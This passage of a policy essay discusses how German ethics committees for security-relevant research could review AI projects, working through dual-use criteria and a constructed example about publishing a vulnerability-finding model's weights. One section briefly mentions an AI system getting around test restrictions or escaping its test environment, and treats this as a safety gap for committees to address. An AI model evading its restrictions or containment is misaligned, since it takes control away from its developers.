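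Siegmund and Fritsch (2024), the Joint Committee's co-chair and the head of its office, defend self-regulation with the familiar argument that scientists are closer to the subject and more flexible. This is convincing for the pathogen cases, where the advice about variants and safety levels depended on detailed knowledge of the experiments, but much less so for the refusals, where the decisive facts were about companies and armies. Salloch's main point also still holds, because knowing a field well does not make scientists representative of those who bear the risk. A legal duty to consult would not lose this expertise, since the same scientists could still sit on the committee.

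The Joint Committee has tried to improve the system. In June 2023 it sought advice from three external experts, which led it to pay more attention to international cooperation and research security. The model statutes of December 2025 address several weaknesses reported in the surveys, with a lower threshold for applications, short deadlines and the power to take up a case after a tip. The annual report that each KEF is now supposed to send to the Joint Committee may be the most useful change. If most institutions adopt it, the Joint Committee will no longer depend on a questionnaire that half of the recipients don't answer. But the statutes leave consultation voluntary and provide no additional staff.

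The federal and state governments have meanwhile turned to research security. The Wissenschaftsrat (2025), the German science and humanities council that advises both, proposed a national platform in a May 2025 paper that examined security-relevant research, knowledge security, export controls and civil clauses together. The federal research ministry, the state science ministries and the major research organisations agreed on the platform's key points on 19 December 2025, according to the University of Jena's *Establishment of a national platform for research safety*. The Wissenschaftsrat (2026) has announced that it is taking over the platform's service office and that the steering body has held its first meeting. In March, the government told the Bundestag (2026) that it also plans guidelines for sensitive international contexts and better advisory services.

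The platform could relieve the KEFs of work they are badly equipped to do. If a national office could tell a university who owns a foreign company and whether the company works for an army, the local committee could spend its time reviewing the research instead of investigating the company.

Attention and money may go only to countering espionage. In September 2026, politicians from the SPD, the CDU and the Greens called for a nationwide review of research security after reports of security flaws at CISPA, the Helmholtz centre for information security (*Politiker fordern Sicherheitscheks für Forschungseinrichtungen*, 2026). Such a review may well be necessary, but it would miss a project that has reliable partners and well-protected computers and whose results become dangerous once published.

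## Extending the review to risky AI research

Some AI projects become dangerous in the same way, once a model is published. KEFs can already review these projects under their existing rules, but few seem to reach a committee, and the Joint Committee illustrates the risks of AI mainly with published studies.

### AI projects under the present rules

Three of Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert's seven case studies concern AI. They include the toxic-molecule study and the project on software flaws, whose researchers also want to develop automatic defences.

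The remaining case is an algorithm that predicts people's sexual orientation from portrait photos. Its developers trained it on pictures of openly homosexual and heterosexual people to find out which features such algorithms rely on and to learn about the limits of human perception. A government that criminalizes homosexuality could use the same method to look for suspects, and would need little more than photos and a competent programmer. Even inaccurate predictions could do harm, because the police could arrest people the algorithm had misclassified. A review limited to weapons would miss this project, but the KEFs' definition covers it because the misuse would harm dignity and freedom.

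Some universities expect more such cases. The University of Lübeck's *Committee for the Ethics of Safety- and Security-Relevant Research (KEsF)* page lists AI, robotics and digital security, along with viruses and genetic engineering, among the fields likely to raise safety issues. The university's senate adopted the committee's statutes in August 2022, but the committee did not meet until about 18 months later.

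At the University of Hamburg, the central committee gives general advice and leaves individual cases to specialist commissions in the faculties, according to the university's *Central Committee for Ethics in Security-Relevant Research (ZKEF)* page. Computer scientists have a commission in their own department, whose reviewers probably understand a machine learning project better than a mixed committee of five would. For each study that needs an evaluation, the researcher in charge signs the university's *Basic Questionnaire* and attaches the participants' information and consent forms. But a team that trains a model on program code has no participants, so it may not realize that an ethics commission is responsible for its work.

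The EU's AI Act does not fill this gap. Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues point out in *Ethics Review of AI research* (2025) that the Act's obligations fall mainly on developers and users of AI systems, and that it does not directly cover scientific research. The Act still matters to researchers who want their work to lead to a product, so ZEVEDI's *Zur forschungsethischen Begutachtung von KI-Forschungsprojekten* (2025), guidance for university ethics committees from a German centre for responsible digitalisation, has applicants consider early which of the Act's high-risk areas a later product might fall into. Those areas, such as education, employment and border control, describe what a system is for. A KEF is more concerned with uses the developers never wanted, and it can raise them long before a product exists.

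### Proposals for reviewing AI research

In *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, Brenneis (2025) argues that researchers should consider misuse at the start of a project because AI is difficult to govern. Brenneis recommends checklists and pre-registration, in which researchers file their plans before they begin. Brenneis also sees a crucial role for research ethics committees with procedures tailored to AI.

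Pre-registration could be particularly useful for a KEF. Before training a model, a team would write down what it expects the model to be able to do and which abilities would make it too dangerous to publish. Without this record, a team that has worked on a model for two years can easily persuade itself that the result is harmless. The record would have to stay confidential, because a public register of dangerous ideas would itself be a risk.

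Oxford researchers and ethics committee members discussed the same problem at a half-day workshop in March 2024. They agreed that existing principles and procedures were still a good basis for reviewing AI research, but doubted that the procedures were fast enough. The best technique for a study may change between approval and the start of work. Kerasidou and colleagues report two suggestions: a panel of AI experts whom committees could consult at short notice, and periodic reviews during a project. Both are plausible, but they are based on the opinions of people at one university rather than on a trial.

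Adding a specialist committee for AI could create another problem, because two bodies might then have to examine the same project. Brenneis and Gehring, who write about data-driven medicine, prefer a single review that is interdisciplinary from the start. Medical ethics committees, many of which also serve as KEFs, would need different members for this.

ZEVEDI has the most detailed criteria, 26 of them, and states for each when a positive vote is not appropriate. If applicants have not thought properly about dual use, the committee should demand improvements or vote against the project. Applicants should explain how they will rule out unwanted uses, or at least make them less likely or less attractive. These criteria are stricter than the Joint Committee's key questions, where no answer automatically counts against a project. ZEVEDI also applies them to basic research. It notes that German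 computer science has hardly any professional culture of research ethics, which may be one reason so few AI projects have reached a KEF.

Ethicists and philosophers of technology, with help from lawyers, have written a handbook for the KEFs, *Guideline on dual use and misuse of research for committees for ethics* (Heinrichs, Ergin Aslan and colleagues, 2025). It came out of DUMFE, a project at the Jülich research centre. According to the project's final report, *Klausurwoche Dual Use und Missbrauch von Forschungsergebnissen (DUMFE)* (Heinrichs and Ergin Aslan), the participants began with biological weapons but found this example too narrow once they had compared it with encryption algorithms, psychological findings and drones. They discussed publication limits, funding restrictions and legal bans, as well as ways for a project to make misuse harder or misusers identifiable. Since the right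 measures depend on the project, they settled on a procedure that works across disciplines. Several universities asked for the guideline before it was published, so there is evidently demand for more help than the Joint Committee's documents provide.

In *Dual use concerns of generative AI and large language models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2024) propose applying the life-science framework for dual use research of concern to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The KEFs already apply a version of that framework to every discipline. The details are hard to work out for language models because they have no single use that a committee could put on a list, whereas a biologist can name the virus and the experiment that cause concern.

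### A constructed example: publishing model weights

Suppose a university group has trained a model that finds flaws in software. It wants to publish a paper and put the model's weights online so that other scientists can check the results and small software projects can look for flaws in their own programs for free. The group has reliable partners, and no law forbids the release. It asks the KEF for advice before publishing.

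The committee would need an IT security specialist. It would also ask who funds the work and who will see the results early, because governments have an interest in such tools. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) note in *Creative Uses of IT* that cyberspace now counts as a military domain.

To judge directness, the committee has to know how much work an attacker would still have to do after downloading the model. The group could measure this in a sealed test environment by recording how long people of differing skill take and how much help they need. Misuse is direct if a student needs only an afternoon, but not if a specialist needs several weeks, because substantial steps then remain. Equipment is hardly an obstacle. In biology, experts are discussing AI-based checks on orders to companies that make DNA, which could stop some dangerous projects at the supplier, but someone who has downloaded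 a model that finds software flaws does not need a supplier.

The committee would then compare the model with what is already public. The group could run its model and the best freely downloadable one on the same programs. If the new model finds hardly any additional flaws, publishing it adds little risk but also little benefit. Models available only through a company's service should count for less, because the company can keep records and block users.

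As a countermeasure, the group can report the flaws it has found to the software's developers and wait for repairs before publishing. The repairs make a list of those flaws less dangerous, but they don't address the flaws that other people will find by using the model on programs the group never tested.

Once the group publishes the weights, it also cannot recall the model, because it cannot delete other people's copies. It cannot see how people use those copies, and releasing a safer version does not remove them. Built-in restrictions offer limited protection, because people who have the weights can retrain the model to remove the restrictions. The KEF can normally withdraw its approval when an unexpected risk appears, but doing so after the release would not affect the copies people already have.

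Refusing publication altogether would have costs too. Other scientists could not test the group's claims, and small software projects would lose a tool that might protect their users. The committee could therefore suggest releasing the work in stages:

| What the group releases | Who can use it | What the group can do if misuse appears |
|---|---|---|
| A paper without the model or sensitive details | Everyone | Hold back everything else |
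| A testing service on the group's computers | Approved developers, for their own software | Check the records, block a user or shut the service down |
| Weights under contract | Named research teams | Demand deletion, though it cannot be sure that every copy is gone |
| Weights online | Everyone | Nothing that affects existing copies |

The most reasonable decision would probably be positive, with conditions. The group could publish the paper and open the testing service, but would have to return to the committee before giving the weights to anyone else. Small software projects would still get most of the benefit. The group would have to pay for the service, check that users own the software they submit, and protect the weights from theft.

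The project may also have promised to make its results reusable. ZEVEDI expects researchers to archive the parts of an AI system so that others can find and use them, and the lack of a plan for this can count against an application. An archive with controlled access should satisfy both demands.

When the group returns, it may argue that someone else has since published a similar model. This is a fair argument in a single case, but it becomes dangerous if every group uses it. Each release then looks like a small step beyond the last, and downloadable models become steadily more capable even though no committee ever approved a large increase in risk. A KEF should therefore also compare the model with what was public when the project began, which is easier if the group pre-registered its plans.

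### Harm that nobody intended

The example fits the KEFs' rules because the danger comes from people who misuse the model. An AI system could also do damage by acting against its developers' intentions, for instance by getting around the restrictions in a test. The usual definition of security-relevant research does not cover this. The nearest equivalent in virus research is the escape of a pathogen, for which Germany has detailed laboratory rules. The AI Act provides no comparable protection for a university's AI experiment because it does not directly cover research.

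A change to the statutes could close part of the gap. The University of Lübeck defines its committee's remit as projects that pose risks to life, health, freedom and other protected interests, and treats misuse by third parties as one source of such risks. The German word "Sicherheit" means both safety and security, so this wider reading is natural. ZEVEDI has applicants explain how far they can predict their system's behaviour and how they will test it, though it does this to assess the quality of the research. A KEF could ask the same question to assess safety, and also ask what the system can access and who can stop it.

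The wider remit would require different expertise. A lawyer and an ethicist cannot tell from a written application whether an AI system could escape its test environment. They would need a technical report from someone outside the project. Some committees already lack staff for their work.

### General-purpose models and changing capabilities

Directness is harder to judge for general-purpose models than for results with a fairly definite use. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert describe a study in which researchers from the US military used ChatGPT to plan operations in simulated battles. After suitable training, it produced precise plans very quickly and did better than programs built for the purpose. A committee reviewing ChatGPT before its release would have had to think of this use and many others.

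Testing a model for a short list of dangerous abilities would be more practical. The tests should allow for extra training and software that users may add. The Joint Committee could draw up the list without giving up its opposition to "red lines", because the test results would help a KEF see where to look more closely but would not decide the case. ZEVEDI also suggests building a system so that it works only in its intended field. This may be effective for a specialised service that the researchers run themselves, but much less so for published weights.

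A test result can also become outdated during the project. At Ostfalia University of Applied Sciences in Lower Saxony, researchers should apply to the KEF, even if they have done so before, when security-relevant aspects emerge after the work has begun. This is sensible, but it relies on the team noticing that its model has become more capable. Periodic reviews, as the Oxford workshop suggested, would reduce that dependence. A scheduled review could still come too late, for example after the model's weights have gone online, so the committee should also tie reviews to events, such as a much larger training run, new access to the internet, or a planned release. A small panel could handle most of these follow-ups and call in the full committee only if something important had changed.

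### Research in companies

The KEFs have no authority over companies, which build the most capable models, because the system is based on academic self-regulation. Even the toxic-molecule study came from a company. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert point out that Germany's legal rules for risky pathogen experiments, by contrast, also apply to private laboratories.

Universities can extend the review to some company research by requiring it for joint projects. Conferences and journals can reach more of this research, because company researchers publish there too. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation with members from industry, universities and civil society, recommends that conferences and journals set up separate reviews for papers with risky consequences. These reviews come late in a project, however, and miss models that a company releases without submitting a paper.

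A company could also set up its own committee and copy many of the KEF rules. Its advice might even have more effect than a KEF's, since managers can order employees to follow it, which a university cannot easily do with a professor. The difficulty would be independence, because employees who review their company's next model may depend on its success, whereas a chemist who reviews a colleague's virus project has little to gain from the result. Reviewers can also be close to the interests involved in the German system. In the Joint Committee's register, the biotechnology industry association names its own board as the responsible body. An AI company would need outside members who have access to the test results and are free to report a disagreement to someone outside the company.

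### Advice or permission

The KEFs' advice is also non-binding, which matters more when a step is irreversible. In the example above, the group could ignore the committee's advice and publish the weights the same day.

Belgium has a stricter arrangement. KU Leuven's *Research Security, Dual Use Research and Human Rights* describes the Flemish university's single policy on research security, dual use, and potential partners directly involved in serious human rights violations. Funders can also make ethics review binding. Applicants to the Flemish research funder FWO complete an ethics checklist, which becomes part of the grant agreement if they are funded. They must then seek approval from their institution's responsible ethics committee for the issues identified, and may not begin the sensitive work until they have all the necessary approvals. The German agroecology call required a consultation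 but not approval.

There are good reasons not to give KEFs the same power over all AI research. Participants in the Oxford workshop feared that committees would be too strict with AI because it is new, and argued that the mere presence of AI in a project should not determine how closely a committee examines it. Researchers can disregard bad advice from an overcautious KEF, but a KEF with a veto can stop work that would have helped developers repair their software. Two universities could also reach opposite decisions on the same model, and a researcher's freedom would then depend on where they worked.

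A veto could also make researchers less honest in reviews. Researchers can describe their doubts openly to a committee that only advises them. If they needed its permission, they would have a reason to play down the risks, or to move the project to a company that no KEF can review. Haug and Becker, the presidents of the Leopoldina and the DFG, add that having to eliminate every risk through complex documentation and reviews could paralyse research.

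These objections are strongest against a general duty to obtain approval, and weaker against a rule that applies only to publishing the weights of models that have shown a dangerous ability in an agreed test. Such a rule would affect few projects, leave the research itself unrestricted, and cover the one step that nobody can undo. It would need a short deadline and a way to appeal. The DFG or the research ministry could try it as a grant condition, though that would not cover models that companies fund themselves.
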